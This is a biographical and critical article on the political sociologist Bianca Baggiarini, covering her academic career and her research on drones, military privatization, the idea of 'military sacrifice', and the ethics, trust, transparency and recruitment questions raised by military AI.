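# Bianca Baggiarini: Career and Research on Drones and Military AI

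## Education and academic posts

Bianca Baggiarini is a political sociologist who studies how drones, private military contractors and artificial intelligence change soldiering, and how societies justify the wars they fight with them. Baggiarini has been a lecturer in international relations at Deakin University in Melbourne since 2025. University of Toronto Press published Baggiarini's book on drones and military privatization, *Governing Military Sacrifice*, in 2026.

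On Deakin University's staff page, *Dr Bianca Baggiarini*, Baggiarini places this research between critical studies of war and international political sociology, which applies sociologists' methods to world politics. The research is about "remote and autonomous systems", military machines that people operate from a distance or that can carry out some tasks without direct human control. Before moving to Melbourne, Baggiarini worked at two institutions in Canberra with close links to the Australian military.

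### Simon Fraser and York

Baggiarini took a BA in political science and an MA in sociology at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia, then a PhD in sociology at York University in Toronto. Baggiarini's (2017) dissertation, *Drone Warfare and the Governing of Sacrifice*, is dated November 2017, while ANU's staff page, *Bianca Baggiarini*, dates the degree to 2018. The dates probably differ because universities often confer a doctorate some months after the candidate submits the final text.

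The committee members were Brian Singer and Michael Nijhawan, who taught in sociology at York, and David Mutimer, who taught in political science there. Baggiarini thanks them together and does not say which of them supervised her.

The dissertation is about how drone warfare affects the old belief that citizens prove their citizenship by risking death as soldiers. Baggiarini had earlier addressed the same question in relation to private contractors, in a 2014 article on military privatization for *St Antony's International Review*, and has continued to study drones and contractors together. According to ANU, the 2026 book draws on interviews with advocates and critics of drones.

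### The Defence Force Academy and UNSW Canberra

From 2019 to 2022, Baggiarini worked at UNSW Canberra, the University of New South Wales campus at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The academy trains future army, navy and air force officers while they study for a degree. The Australian Defence Force provides the military training, and UNSW, a civilian university, provides the degrees under an agreement with the Department of Defence. UNSW advertises its "long-standing and deep ties with Defence" as a competitive advantage in *Exploring the human-machine relationship*, a page about its research on autonomous systems.

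Sources differ on the post's title. ANU calls it a lectureship. In an author profile for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, Baggiarini calls it a job as a "post-doctoral researcher", and on the Deakin page she counts it as one of "two post-docs". Both titles may describe the same job, since Australian universities can employ postdoctoral researchers and lecturers at the same grade, and someone on a fixed-term contract might reasonably use either. Without a contract or an appointment notice, there is no good reason to prefer one title.

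The source of the money is harder to identify. Deakin University gives only the topic of the work, military AI ethics. The best evidence is in the acknowledgements of an article on military recruitment. Jevglevskaja and Baggiarini's *Future all-volunteer force* (2021) credits award FA9550-18-1-0181 from the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which funds the Air Force's basic research. American military money therefore supported at least this article. It is unclear whether it also paid Baggiarini's salary, since authors routinely credit a grant that covered only part of a project.

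The research group was probably the Values in Defence and Security Technology Group, which Jai Galliott directed at UNSW Canberra. Galliott and Wyatt (2020) report in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this group surveyed more than 800 of the academy's officer cadets and midshipmen in early 2019. Baggiarini then co-wrote a chapter with Galliott and Sean Rupka, *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, about a survey of cadets at the same academy. This was very likely the same survey, although Jevglevskaja and Baggiarini put the number of respondents at nearly 1,000.

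UNSW's brochure for the group, *Value-Sensitive Design*, describes a team of ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, cognitive scientists and engineers, many with active security clearances, and lists the Australian and US Departments of Defence as partners. Such a team would have suited a sociologist working on military AI ethics. But the brochure names only Galliott, so Baggiarini's membership remains an inference from shared publications.

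Galliott also had Australian funding for the University of Queensland's *Programme on the Ethics and Law of Trusted Autonomous Systems*, which ran from January 2019 to June 2024 under Galliott and the law professor Rain Liivoja. The money came from the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre, a $50 million initiative that the federal government launched in 2017. Computerworld's *Killer robot campaign defector to "embed ethics" in autonomous weapons* put the programme's budget at $9 million over five years, including $3.5 million from the two universities. The programme overlapped with Baggiarini's time in Canberra and planned to survey Defence personnel, which suggests a connection but does not establish that the centre funded or employed Baggiarini. Neither the university nor Computerworld names Baggiarini, and the 2021 article credits only the US award.

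Galliott had once signed an open letter calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but had a change of mind in 2015. Galliott then argued that a ban would never happen and that ethicists would do more good by working directly with the people who build the weapons. The programme had critics from the start. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch told Computerworld that the effort was "doomed", because AI experts widely believe that it will never be possible to program ethics and the laws of war into machines. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW, was "severely disappointed" that the university was spending so much on it.

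This was an odd setting for Baggiarini, whose dissertation had condemned drone warfare for spreading "increasingly invisible, and therefore meaningless violence". But it provided data that few critics of military technology get, from the young officers who will have to command the machines.

### The Strategic and Defence Studies Centre

Baggiarini's next post was at the Strategic and Defence Studies Centre of the Australian National University (ANU), also in Canberra. The centre is part of the university's Coral Bell School of Asia Pacific Affairs, and it researches and teaches strategy, war and Australian defence policy. It has looser ties to the Department of Defence than the academy, whose students are already in the military, though its staff have taught serving officers at Defence's staff college under contract.

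Baggiarini taught war studies at the Australian National University (ANU). An ANU course from the first semester of 2024 covered the major military theories since the mid-nineteenth century. Students had to relate each theory to its cultural, technological, political and philosophical origins. The university noted that Baggiarini's research overlapped with much of the content.

The job title again varies by source. ANU lists "Lecturer in military studies" and The Conversation lists "lecturer", while on the Deakin page Baggiarini counts this job as the second of the two post-docs. The ANU entry is out of date. It still presents the lectureship as current, although Baggiarini joined Deakin in 2025, and it calls the 2026 book forthcoming.

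### Drones and autonomous systems

A remotely piloted drone is an aircraft with nobody on board. A crew on the ground, sometimes on another continent, flies it, watches the video feed and decides when to fire. An autonomous system does at least part of its job without a person directing each step. Jevglevskaja and Baggiarini define autonomy as a capability that lets a team of humans and machines make decisions and complete a mission with less human supervision. They use "AI" only for machine learning, in which a system learns from data, and not for older, deterministic systems, in which a programmer fixes the output for each input in advance.

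Autonomy comes in degrees, as the scale that Galliott and Wyatt put to the cadets makes plain. They asked whether respondents would deploy on a combat mission in a team with robots, and described four kinds:

- a robot that needs a human operator to control every function;
- a robot that can perform some preprogrammed functions independently;
- a robot that makes preprogrammed decisions about the use of force in predefined areas;
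- a robot that meets the common definitions of a lethal autonomous weapon.

The MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, is near the bottom of the scale because a human controls its strikes, although it navigates autonomously.

The vast majority of cadets were at least somewhat willing to serve beside robots of the two simpler kinds. That share dropped to 51.7 percent when the robot could make preprogrammed decisions about force. Galliott and Wyatt write that a majority would not deploy with a lethal autonomous weapon. But in their breakdown by service, 41.9 percent of navy respondents, 48.2 percent of army respondents and 50 percent of air force respondents were unwilling or somewhat unwilling, or a little under half overall unless one adds the undecided.

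The distinction between remote and autonomous weapons matters because they raise different moral objections. When a Reaper drone fires, a person has chosen to kill, and critics object that this person was in no danger and far from the consequences. With an autonomous weapon, the objection is that perhaps nobody made the choice. Baggiarini's dissertation is mostly about the distance that drones create, while the work from Canberra onwards deals more with questions about machine decisions. The phrase "remote and autonomous systems" covers both kinds of weapon because both move the soldier further from the fighting.

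### Casualty aversion

Casualty aversion is the reluctance of governments and publics to accept deaths among their own troops, as distinct from a reluctance to kill. Baggiarini opens the dissertation with an example of the difference, a US special forces raid on a Yemeni village in January 2017. The raid killed twenty-five civilians and one American, the Navy SEAL William "Ryan" Owens. Owens's father, Bill, called the mission stupid. He pointed out that for two years the United States had used only missiles and drones in Yemen, "because there was not a target worth one American life".

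Baggiarini treats this attitude as a main reason for the turn to drones, and cites a journalists' count of 563 strikes, largely by drones, during Barack Obama's two terms as president, against 57 under George W. Bush. The figures show how fast the practice grew, but they are weaker evidence of the motive, because the technology was also improving and military planners had other reasons to want it. Baggiarini lists some of these reasons, including better battlefield awareness and more data, but suggests that a surer way of avoiding casualties may have been the most important.

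*Outsourcing Death, Sacrifice and Remembrance*, a chapter on what scholars call remote warfare published by E-International Relations, includes special forces and private military companies alongside drones as ways to keep a country's own soldiers out of danger. Contractors matter particularly for Baggiarini because they can help a government keep fighting after it brings its soldiers home. When Obama withdrew most US troops from Afghanistan at the end of 2014, private personnel stayed on and air attacks increased.

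### Critical military studies

ANU lists critical military studies among the fields that Baggiarini brings together. The field differs from conventional strategic studies, the traditional focus of places like the Strategic and Defence Studies Centre. Strategists ask how a state can use or threaten force to get what it wants, and which weapons and alliances it needs to do so. They usually take the existence of armed forces for granted. Scholars in critical military studies ask how a society comes to regard organised violence as normal or honourable, and whose deaths it mourns. They need not be pacifists, but they do not start from the military's own view of the problem.

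The two approaches can lead to very different conclusions, even from what is probably the same survey of cadets. Galliott and Wyatt wanted to know what would make young officers willing to work with robots. They recommended training to get officers used to autonomous systems, along with war games and experiments in small units, so that Australia could keep its military advantage. Galliott and colleagues, now including Baggiarini, also found the cadets open to working with autonomous systems under the right conditions. But they read the answers as a sign of what happens to soldiering when armed forces behave like ordinary employers in a labour market, and warned against "unchecked technological fetishism".

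Galliott is named on both publications, so the people working with the two approaches overlap. Baggiarini has continued to work with both at Deakin, where the research includes a project on deterrence supported by a small grant from the Department of Defence.

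## Drones, contractors and the decline of military sacrifice

Baggiarini uses "military sacrifice" to mean a soldier's death or injury, understood as an offering to a nation that owes something in return. Baggiarini argues in the dissertation that US governments have tried to fight without such sacrifice since the Vietnam War, and that private contractors and drones help them do it. Baggiarini thinks this results in more violence, which people at home find easier to ignore.

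### The raid in Yemen

Ryan Owens died on 29 January 2017 in a raid in Yemen that went wrong from the start. Drones flew lower than usual over the village that night, which apparently alerted the people there. An aircraft crash-landed, and the firefight lasted fifty minutes. Nine of the civilians killed were children under thirteen.

The White House still called the raid a success. Sean Spicer, the press secretary, said that anyone who disagreed did a disservice to Owens's life. Two other spokespeople talked of Owens's "ultimate sacrifice", and one said Americans were forever in his debt. President Trump told Congress that Owens's legacy would be "etched into eternity".

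Baggiarini argues that this language takes the politics out of the event. Voters and journalists can argue about whether the raid was worth doing, but once the death is called a sacrifice, anyone who questions the raid seems to insult the dead man. The word also helps to excuse the deaths of the villagers, since a noble death suggests a noble mission.

Owens's father, Bill, refused to meet the president when his son's body came home, and said that "Trump should not hide behind my son's death to prevent an investigation". He also asked why the government suddenly needed "this grand display". Baggiarini stresses that last phrase. Putting soldiers on the ground where they might die was normal in earlier wars, but by 2017 a soldier's father could see it as showing off.

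### From the citizen-soldier to the drone

Baggiarini traces the citizen-soldier back to the French Revolution. Once sovereignty passed from the king to the people, citizens had a reason to die for the state, because it was supposed to be theirs. In return, the state honoured the dead and looked after the survivors. The high point of this bargain in the United States was the G.I. Bill of 1944, which gave veterans cheap mortgages, unemployment insurance and money for college.

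The Vietnam War damaged the bargain. One of Baggiarini's interviewees recalled that draftees deserted, took drugs and sometimes shot their officers. Another, a veteran, said the men had not been fighting "for God and country" and mostly wanted to get home alive. The United States ended the draft in 1973. Later governments became much more nervous about casualties, especially in what Baggiarini calls wars of choice, where the country's survival is not at stake and each dead soldier is a political problem.

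A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, George W. Bush signed a law that authorised force against those responsible. Baggiarini calls the law an invitation to endless war, because governments have stretched it to cover groups with looser and looser ties to al-Qaeda. A national-security lawyer told Baggiarini that the connection between the attacks and the people the United States was now killing was "pretty shaky".

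The US government wanted to use force almost without limit while losing almost none of its own soldiers. Baggiarini calls this tension the paradox of sacrifice, in which the state both demands the sacrifice of its soldiers and disavows it. A Pentagon strategy paper from 2012 expresses both attitudes. In the introduction, Barack Obama thanks the troops for their "extraordinary sacrifices". The paper then describes a "smaller and leaner" force that will no longer be large enough for long occupations, and Leon Panetta, the defence secretary, promised more money for special forces and unmanned systems. Canada's government under Stephen Harper was much more open about sacrifice, and budgeted $28 million to commemorate the War of 1812.

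Contractors ease the tension because their deaths get little public attention. Baggiarini cites figures that Micah Zenko of the Council on Foreign Relations published in 2016. Afghanistan then had about 28,600 contractors and 9,800 US troops, and Iraq had about 7,800 contractors and 4,100 US troops. More contractors than US troops had died in the two countries under Obama, and the Pentagon had no reliable way of counting them. Contractors also did not count toward the official limits on troop numbers, so a government could send more people to a war than it admitted to.

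Drones go further, because the crew is not in the war zone at all. In Baggiarini's view, this weakens an old check on violence. A public whose own soldiers are dying has a reason to ask what a war is for. If nobody from home is at risk, the war can go on with little public attention. Baggiarini concludes that the violence becomes "meaningless", in the sense that it no longer has the meaning a citizen's death once gave it.

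### Publicity, surplus and embodiment

Baggiarini then describes three things that military sacrifice needs, and how contractors and drones take each of them away.

**Publicity** means that people recognise a death or injury as a public matter. Contractors work under private agreements, which can keep even serious allegations from the public. Baggiarini discusses an employee of the contractor KBR who said she was raped in Iraq. Her contract required private arbitration, and it took her fifteen months to get the case into open court, where the jury found for KBR. The case also shows that publicity can be regained, since she testified to a Senate committee and Congress stopped the military from hiring companies that force such claims into arbitration.

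Governments also hide military deaths without using contractors or drones. Baggiarini notes that photographs of flag-draped coffins no longer circulate as they did during Vietnam. But the Pentagon banned press photographs of returning coffins in 1991, a decade before the first armed drone strikes, and lifted the ban in 2009, when the drone campaign was growing.

**Surplus** is the political value that a death leaves behind. A nation can use its dead soldiers to tell a story about itself, with medals, cemeteries and days of remembrance. It can't do the same with a dead contractor, who may be a foreigner and who went for the pay. One interviewee, V.H., served in Iraq with the National Guard in 2004 and 2005, then went to Afghanistan as a contractor in 2011 because he was unemployed and about to lose his house. He was unarmed in Afghanistan and said he saw more combat there than in Iraq, but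 if he had died there, his death would probably not have counted as a sacrifice.

**Embodiment** is the simplest of the three. Sacrifice requires a risk of bodily harm, which a drone crew thousands of miles from the battlefield does not face. The best evidence for this is the dispute over a medal that Panetta announced in 2013. Drone pilots could win it, and it ranked above the Purple Heart, which goes to the wounded. Two months later his successor, Chuck Hagel, who had two Purple Hearts from Vietnam, cancelled it and offered a small device to pin on existing medals. One of Baggiarini's interviewees described future wars as "totally unheroic warfare from the very top to the very bottom".

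### The interviews

Baggiarini carried out twenty semi-structured interviews by phone or Skype between late 2013 and early 2017. Baggiarini recruited some participants by email and others through snowball sampling, in which one interviewee introduces the next, and divided them into two groups. The "practitioners" were defence experts, drone lobbyists and former members of the military who had gone to work in the industry. The "critics" were veterans, anti-drone activists and two former soldiers whom the media called whistleblowers.

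Many practitioners ignored Baggiarini's emails or turned down the request. Those who agreed used a lot of acronyms and talked about efficiency and clean, humanitarian war, often as though the spread of drones was inevitable. Baggiarini was surprised to find them likeable. The critics talked about trauma and suffering, usually their own. Many of them had been poor or short of work before they enlisted, and many came home with post-traumatic stress disorder or brain injuries. Baggiarini was more interested in how people spoke than in what they reported, which is normal in discourse analysis.

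Twenty interviews are enough to show that these two ways of talking exist, but not how common either one is. The contrast is partly a product of the sampling, because Baggiarini found practitioners at industry conferences and many of the veterans through an anti-war organisation. A better test would have been to interview people who neither sell the technology nor campaign against it, such as serving drone crews. All the interviewees were in the United States, Canada or Europe, so none spoke from a place where the drones were striking.

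Baggiarini calls this the first study to include both advocates and critics of drones. Including both is a merit, but the interviews mainly illustrate an argument that rests mostly on speeches, policy documents and other scholars' theories.

### Do drones cause more violence?

In the dissertation's methods chapter, Baggiarini rejects the search for causes and origins as "a fruitless endeavor" and prefers to speak of correlation and "congruent effects", meaning developments that fit together without one clearly producing the other. This approach works for much of the dissertation. For example, the observation that Obama praised sacrifice in a document that set out plans to avoid it does not depend on a causal claim.

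Baggiarini's conclusion that drone warfare "contributes to the expansion" of violence is, by contrast, a causal claim. It means there would have been less violence without the drones. To support it, one has to say what the United States would have done instead. It might have sent soldiers, bombed from piloted aircraft, or done nothing.

Bill Owens's remark is some of the best evidence for Baggiarini's argument. If no target in Yemen was worth one American life, then without drones the U.S. government would probably have left alone many of the people it killed there, because killing them would have meant risking soldiers. The troop limits are a similar reason to think that contractors enlarge a war. But in the raid the government did risk its soldiers, and the result was a massacre of civilians. If the alternative to a drone strike is a raid like that one, the drone may well kill fewer people.

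The idea that sacrifice restrains violence is also open to doubt. Baggiarini admits that sacrifice has historically justified and expanded war as well as limiting it. By the dissertation's figure, more than nineteen million people died in combat in the Second World War, when sacrifice was most respected. The deaths of conscripts helped turn the public against the Vietnam War, but only after years of fighting. One interviewee recalled the carpet-bombing of that period and said that US forces could not do the same today. Drones may make it easier to start using force and also reduce how much damage each use does, but Baggiarini's evidence does not show which effect is larger.

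### Who lets die?

The theory behind the paradox comes from Michel Foucault, who distinguished sovereign power from biopower. Sovereign power is the ruler's right to take life. Biopower manages a population's health, birth rate and life expectancy so that people live longer and more productively. Baggiarini sums up sovereign power as "let die" and biopower as "make live", and argues that drones reconcile the two by letting the state kill abroad while it protects its soldiers.

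In his lecture of 17 March 1976, Foucault said that the old sovereign had the right to take life or let live, while the newer power makes live and lets die. Baggiarini quotes the first formula correctly but then attributes "let die" to the sovereign.

A missile strike takes life, but the uncounted death of a contractor or the poor care given to a returning veteran is closer to letting someone die. Foucault associates letting die with biopower, so by his scheme some of Baggiarini's best examples of vanishing sacrifice belong to biopower.

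It also makes the paradox less surprising. Foucault had already asked how a power devoted to life could kill, and his answer was racism, which divides those whose lives the state fosters from those it may kill for their sake. Baggiarini discusses this answer at some length. A drone strike that kills Yemenis to keep Americans safe fits Foucault's answer quite well, and explaining it doesn't require a second kind of power to balance the first.

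The mistake does not ruin the dissertation, because the paradox can be restated without Foucault: governments want the authority to send soldiers to their deaths, and they also promise to keep them alive. This version is clearer, and it is enough for most of the examples. But the mistake does weaken the larger claim that drones settle a conflict between two forms of power, since that claim depends on how the two are distinguished.

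### The war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the obvious objection today. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, both armies have used enormous numbers of drones and suffered enormous casualties. Ukraine has conscripted its citizens and buried its dead as defenders of the nation. Soldiers are still on the battlefield, and drones have made it harder for them to survive there.

Much of this falls outside the dissertation's scope. Baggiarini was writing about a rich, casualty-averse country that attacked much weaker enemies far from home. Baggiarini also writes that sacrifice would probably return as a powerful principle if a "properly moral and just war" came along, and Ukraine's defense of its own territory against an invasion is a very clear case of such a war.

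Still, Ukraine counts against the stronger statements. In the abstract, Baggiarini describes drone warfare as a style of violence that "always-already transcends" the vulnerabilities of the citizen-soldier. But it transcends them only when one side has the drones, its crews are out of reach and its government can choose whether to fight. The caveat also makes the thesis hard to refute, because whenever sacrifice thrives, a defender can reply that the public must have thought the war was just.

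Russia only partly fits Baggiarini's argument about contractors. The Wagner Group, a private military company, recruited convicts from Russian prisons and sent them to fight around the city of Bakhmut, where large numbers died. As Baggiarini would expect, the government did not have to treat these deaths as a national loss. But Russia is not a liberal democracy trying to avoid bloodshed, and it used a private company so that it could accept more deaths.

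### From the dissertation to the book

The idea came from Baggiarini's earlier work on military contractors. In work from 2013 that the dissertation cites, Baggiarini argued that private military companies combine the state's power to kill with its wish to preserve its own soldiers' lives. The 2014 article and a chapter published in 2015 also dealt with privatization. The dissertation's main addition was to treat drones as the next step, which Baggiarini calls the "technological expression" of privatization. A government used to paying other people to take the risks will find it easier to use drones instead.

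*Governing Military Sacrifice* (2026) keeps most of this structure. It is 226 pages long, much shorter than the dissertation, and has no separate methods chapter. The publisher's description repeats the argument about casualty aversion after Vietnam but uses the bolder phrase "post-sacrificial world". The clearest change is in the last chapter, which was called "Non-Sacrificial War" in the dissertation and is called "Anti-social War" in Baggiarini's book.

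The new claim in the blurb is that technology is creating an "anti-social" kind of conflict that limits people's ability to criticise war and to prevent its outbreak. "Anti-social" probably refers to a war that requires nothing of the society that wages it, since the dissertation already described wars that no longer call on a national audience. The claim about prevention goes further than the claim that violence has lost its meaning. It implies that some wars will happen because the public can no longer stop them. Supporting this would require the kind of causal evidence that Baggiarini declined to look for in 2017.

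The blurb also includes the question of whether the future of war may be "a return to the past". One possible reading comes from the dissertation, where Baggiarini points out that for most of history rulers fought with hired soldiers who owed no loyalty to a nation, and that armies of citizens became the norm only after the French Revolution.

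## Military AI: recruitment, trust, memory and deterrence

*Future all-volunteer force* (2021), by Natalia Jevglevskaja and Baggiarini, argues that modern armed forces can lose AI specialists to employers who pay more, much as an army of hired soldiers can lose its troops to a higher bidder. An all-volunteer force recruits its members rather than conscripting them. Jevglevskaja had also written with Rain Liivoja, the law professor who ran the Queensland programme with Galliott, about humanitarian arguments for arms control.

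The article appeared in a journal published by Australia's Department of Defence. It is much more practical than Baggiarini's dissertation, which treats removing soldiers from danger as a political problem. In the article, Jevglevskaja and Baggiarini count this among the purposes of automation and mostly ask how to find the staff it requires.

### Tasks and occupations

Jevglevskaja and Baggiarini treat a job as a bundle of tasks. They expect AI to take over some tasks in most military jobs, but think it unlikely to take over all the tasks in any one job. Ships already carry guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a person would react too slowly. Robots can clear mines. Supply trucks can follow a lead vehicle with a human driver, which exposes fewer people to roadside bombs.

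They share the common view that machines should support decisions and not make them, and describe the goal as a "computerised co-worker". The naval guns, which exist because nobody has time to approve each shot, don't fit this rule very well.

Jevglevskaja and Baggiarini cite Mick Ryan, an Australian major general, who suggested that a strong battlegroup in 2030 might have as few as 250 to 300 soldiers, with several thousand robots. But they also expect automation to create work. When armed forces bought drones, they retrained pilots to fly them and needed more people to analyse the footage, though the paper concedes in a footnote that AI was doing more and more of this analysis.

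### A calling or a job

Companies want the same specialists. Jevglevskaja and Baggiarini take their shortage figure from a June 2018 Forbes article, which put the number of AI professionals worldwide at about 300,000, with millions of roles available.

Pay is only part of the difficulty in recruiting for AI. In the 1970s, the military sociologist Charles Moskos described the armed forces as shifting from an institution, whose members put it ahead of their own interests, to an occupation, whose members compare its pay and conditions with those of other jobs. Jevglevskaja and Baggiarini think this shift makes recruitment harder, because a soldier who thinks like an employee has little reason to turn down a better offer from a technology company.

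Their evidence that Australian officers think this way comes from the survey of cadets. About a quarter of the cadets ranked money as their top incentive for working alongside robots, but about three quarters put something else first. A cadet might want extra pay for unfamiliar work and still see military service as a calling.

Jevglevskaja and Baggiarini propose four main remedies:

- Armed forces could offer more flexible careers and better incentives. Specialists could join at a higher rank, as military doctors do, or stay in technical work without having to command.
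- They could swap people with industry, sending officers to companies and taking in technology workers for a year or two.
- They could train specialists with universities. China planned cybersecurity schools in which students would do three years of coursework and then a year in a company.
- They need leaders who understand the limits of AI and pay attention to military culture, since soldiers may misuse a system they dislike or refuse to use it.

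Several of these remedies would make the military more like an ordinary employer. Bonuses and short, well-paid contracts suit soldiers who compare job offers. Jevglevskaja and Baggiarini admit that their list is not "free from contradiction", but they don't say how far a military can take this approach before it loses the loyalty they want to protect.

Jevglevskaja and Baggiarini are more cautious about contractors. By one count they cite, external providers were already the Australian Defence Force's second-largest "service", behind the army but ahead of the navy and air force. They warn that outsourcing AI work could make the military less accountable, a concern that continues Baggiarini's earlier argument about privatization. They mainly advise against spending too much on AI and too little on the people who will use it.

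### The forecasts in late 2026

Australia has kept buying the technology. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, Turillazzi (2026) reports that the government has committed up to A$3.8 billion over a decade to the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator, which connects companies and universities with the military to get new equipment into service quickly. Another programme, OneDefence, is combining Defence's scattered data systems so that Defence can analyse the data with AI.

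Turillazzi, a PhD candidate at Baggiarini's old centre at ANU, still sees a need to warn Defence against treating the supply of skilled people as "an afterthought". Turillazzi argues that without enough in-house technical skill, nobody can properly audit an AI system, whatever the rules require, so a military could not supervise what it had bought. This is a better reason to invest in people than the one Jevglevskaja and Baggiarini stressed, which was that a military without specialists would fail to get the benefits of AI.

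The repeated advice does not prove that Defence ignored the 2021 warning. Nor would total enlistment figures, because the warning was about specialists. On a smaller point, Jevglevskaja and Baggiarini proposed waiving citizenship rules for some recruits from allied countries, and Australia has since opened its forces to eligible permanent residents from New Zealand, Britain, the United States and Canada.

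Relations between AI companies and the American military have changed a great deal since 2021, when Jevglevskaja and Baggiarini described a growing divide between the two and mentioned public unease about Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. By late 2024, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all agreed to supply AI models for American defence work through partner companies, as Erskine and Miller (2026) recount in *Computer says, "war"*. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to design AI for weapons. Four months later, the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels.

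Such deals ease the shortage of talent, because a military can use a model without employing the people who built it. They also make the military more dependent on companies, which is the risk that Jevglevskaja and Baggiarini saw in outsourcing.

AI itself has changed even more. Their Australian example was a customised version of IBM's Watson, which searched records of past deployments and suggested a course of action. AI agents can now finish many software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. A specialist with good agents can do much more work, so the 2018 estimate of 300,000 professionals is a poor guide to today's shortage.

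Jevglevskaja and Baggiarini foresaw that people would more often need the skills to oversee a system and less often the skills to do the task themselves. They did not explain how people will learn to spot a machine's mistakes if the machine does the junior work through which they used to learn this.

### What talk of trust does

Baggiarini's research at ANU included what ANU calls "trust discourse", the way officials, engineers and scholars talk about trust when they argue about military AI. She studied how this language shapes the debate.

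Engineers usually ask instead how to build a system that deserves trust and how to test whether people rely on it appropriately. One example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. Researchers can follow pilots over time to see whether they accept the system, and compare the pilots' trust in it with how well it works.

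*Trust in AI*, a 2022 paper from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, applies this approach to military command. *Trust in AI* argues that insisting on "meaningful human control" is no longer enough to reassure people, because AI is spreading through so much of a headquarters' work. QinetiQ, the defence company that released the paper with the institute, says the paper offers a five-dimensional framework for developing trust. The remaining questions include how to build enough trust to reorganise command headquarters and how to educate commanders.

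Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges to measure what makes them trust AI, varying the features of the AI they were judging. The officers generally trusted AI, and trusted it more when its use was non-lethal, when humans oversaw it and when there was international regulation. Lushenko recommends aligning military policy with these attitudes in the hope of increasing trust. Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025) includes a summary of the study.

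In *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), Sian Troath, a researcher at ANU, objects to framing military AI as a question of trust. Troath analysed British, American and Australian military documents and concluded that the language of trust helps armed forces to adopt AI. When the debate is about whether a system is trustworthy, people can easily forget to ask whom the military will use it against, and for what purpose.

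An Australian report fits Troath's description quite well. The Defence Science and Technology Group held a workshop on ethical AI in Canberra in 2019, with 104 people from 45 organisations. The report described Defence's challenge as a matter of timing, with Defence adopting AI in both scenarios. If it adopted AI too late, it might fall behind militarily, and if it did so too early, without enough research, it might cause accidental harm.

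Lushenko's results complicate Troath's argument, however. The officers' trust depended partly on whether the AI would be used to kill and on who regulated it. These are political questions, so discussions of trust need not exclude politics. Engineers could also reply that a weapon that hits the wrong building is worse than one that doesn't, whatever the war is about.

Baggiarini's question is close to Troath's, but Baggiarini would not necessarily give the same answer. The 2021 article treats trust and acceptance largely as practical goals. In it, Jevglevskaja and Baggiarini say that partnerships with industry depend on trust, and call for research on attitudes so that AI systems are "socially accepted" by the public and the people who deploy them.

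### Transparency and the decision to go to war

Baggiarini has taken a clearer position on transparency. Her work on it was part of an ANU project on how AI might affect a government's decision to use force, which Toni Erskine led from 2022 to 2025 with Department of Defence funding. Erskine and Miller distinguish two ways AI could affect that decision. An automated defence system could respond to a threat and in effect start a war, or an AI system could give predictions and recommendations to the people who decide.

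In *Algorithmic war and the dangers of in-visibility, anonymity, and fragmentation*, Baggiarini (2024) calls the desire for more transparent algorithms "misguided". Many critics want this transparency, and critics often call machine-learning systems black boxes because even developers struggle to explain their outputs. AI lets a military see and know more, but Baggiarini argues that it also conceals things through political and social practices, which a more transparent algorithm would not remove. Baggiarini concludes that AI-enabled decisions to use force are likely to undermine democratic legitimacy.

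This might be right. If, for example, a data supplier, a software company, an intelligence analyst and a minister all contributed to a decision to attack, voters could not tell from the published algorithm which of them to blame.

Baggiarini takes a milder position in her policy brief in Erskine's report. She accepts attempts to make the technology transparent, but says social and political transparency should accompany them. She also urges the Australian Defence Force to strengthen its commitment to its own people and to international law, and recommends diplomacy as a counterweight to militarization. Officials from Defence, Foreign Affairs and other departments discussed the project's recommendations at a roundtable in July 2024.

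The brief doesn't say what a government should disclose, which would have been the most useful part. Australian governments can send forces to war without a vote in parliament. A rule could, for example, require ministers to tell parliament whether an AI system had influenced the decision, and to defend the decision there.

Calling technical transparency "misguided" also understates its importance. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who took part in the same project, argues that a state whose AI wrongly causes it to use force will probably have broken international law unless it made an honest and reasonable mistake. Deeks therefore wants Defence's contracts to guarantee good access to information about training data and the system's limits. Investigators could learn a lot from this information, even if most voters would learn little.

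### Memory and "dis-embodied" combat

One of Baggiarini's two current projects is about how societies will remember wars in which fewer of their own soldiers face danger. Deakin University describes the topic as "dis-embodied combat" and the future of wartime memory and commemoration. Baggiarini calls saving "our" soldiers' lives an ethical good "on the surface", and asks what is at stake when a society tries to get beyond injury and death in war. Baggiarini's interest in memory goes back at least to a period at ANU, which included membership in a network of memory researchers.

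The project follows from the book's argument about sacrifice. Many war memorials are lists of names. If a war kills few of a country's own people, there will be few names to carve, and most of the dead will be foreigners whom the country has no tradition of mourning. The public may then forget the war quickly. But commemoration could also change, for example by giving more attention to civilians or to the psychological injuries of drone crews.

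It will be hard to separate the technology's effect on how wars are remembered from the effect of low casualties. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, mostly with piloted aircraft, and lost no one in combat. If people in NATO countries remember that war as faintly as they remember drone campaigns, the technology is probably not the main reason.

### Deterrence and tripwires

The other project is about deterrence, persuading an opponent not to attack by making an attack seem likely to fail or to do the attacker too much harm. Deakin University lists a Department of Defence grant of $40,390 for "Pathways of Deterrence: Causal Chains of 21st Century Signalling", from 12 February 2025 to 15 July 2027. That is less than a full-time researcher's salary for one year. Baggiarini describes a joint project that began in 2024, so the sum may be only Deakin's share, but the grant entry lists no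 other investigator.

The title is surprising because Baggiarini's dissertation rejected the search for causes, which research on deterrence can hardly avoid. Saying that a threat deterred an attack means that the attack would have happened without the threat.

The project covers nuclear issues, "tripwires" and the effect of remote and autonomous systems on deterrence. A tripwire is a force too small to stop an invasion but likely to lose soldiers in one. Those deaths would make it very hard for the soldiers' government to stay out of the war. The Western garrisons in Berlin served as tripwires during the Cold War.

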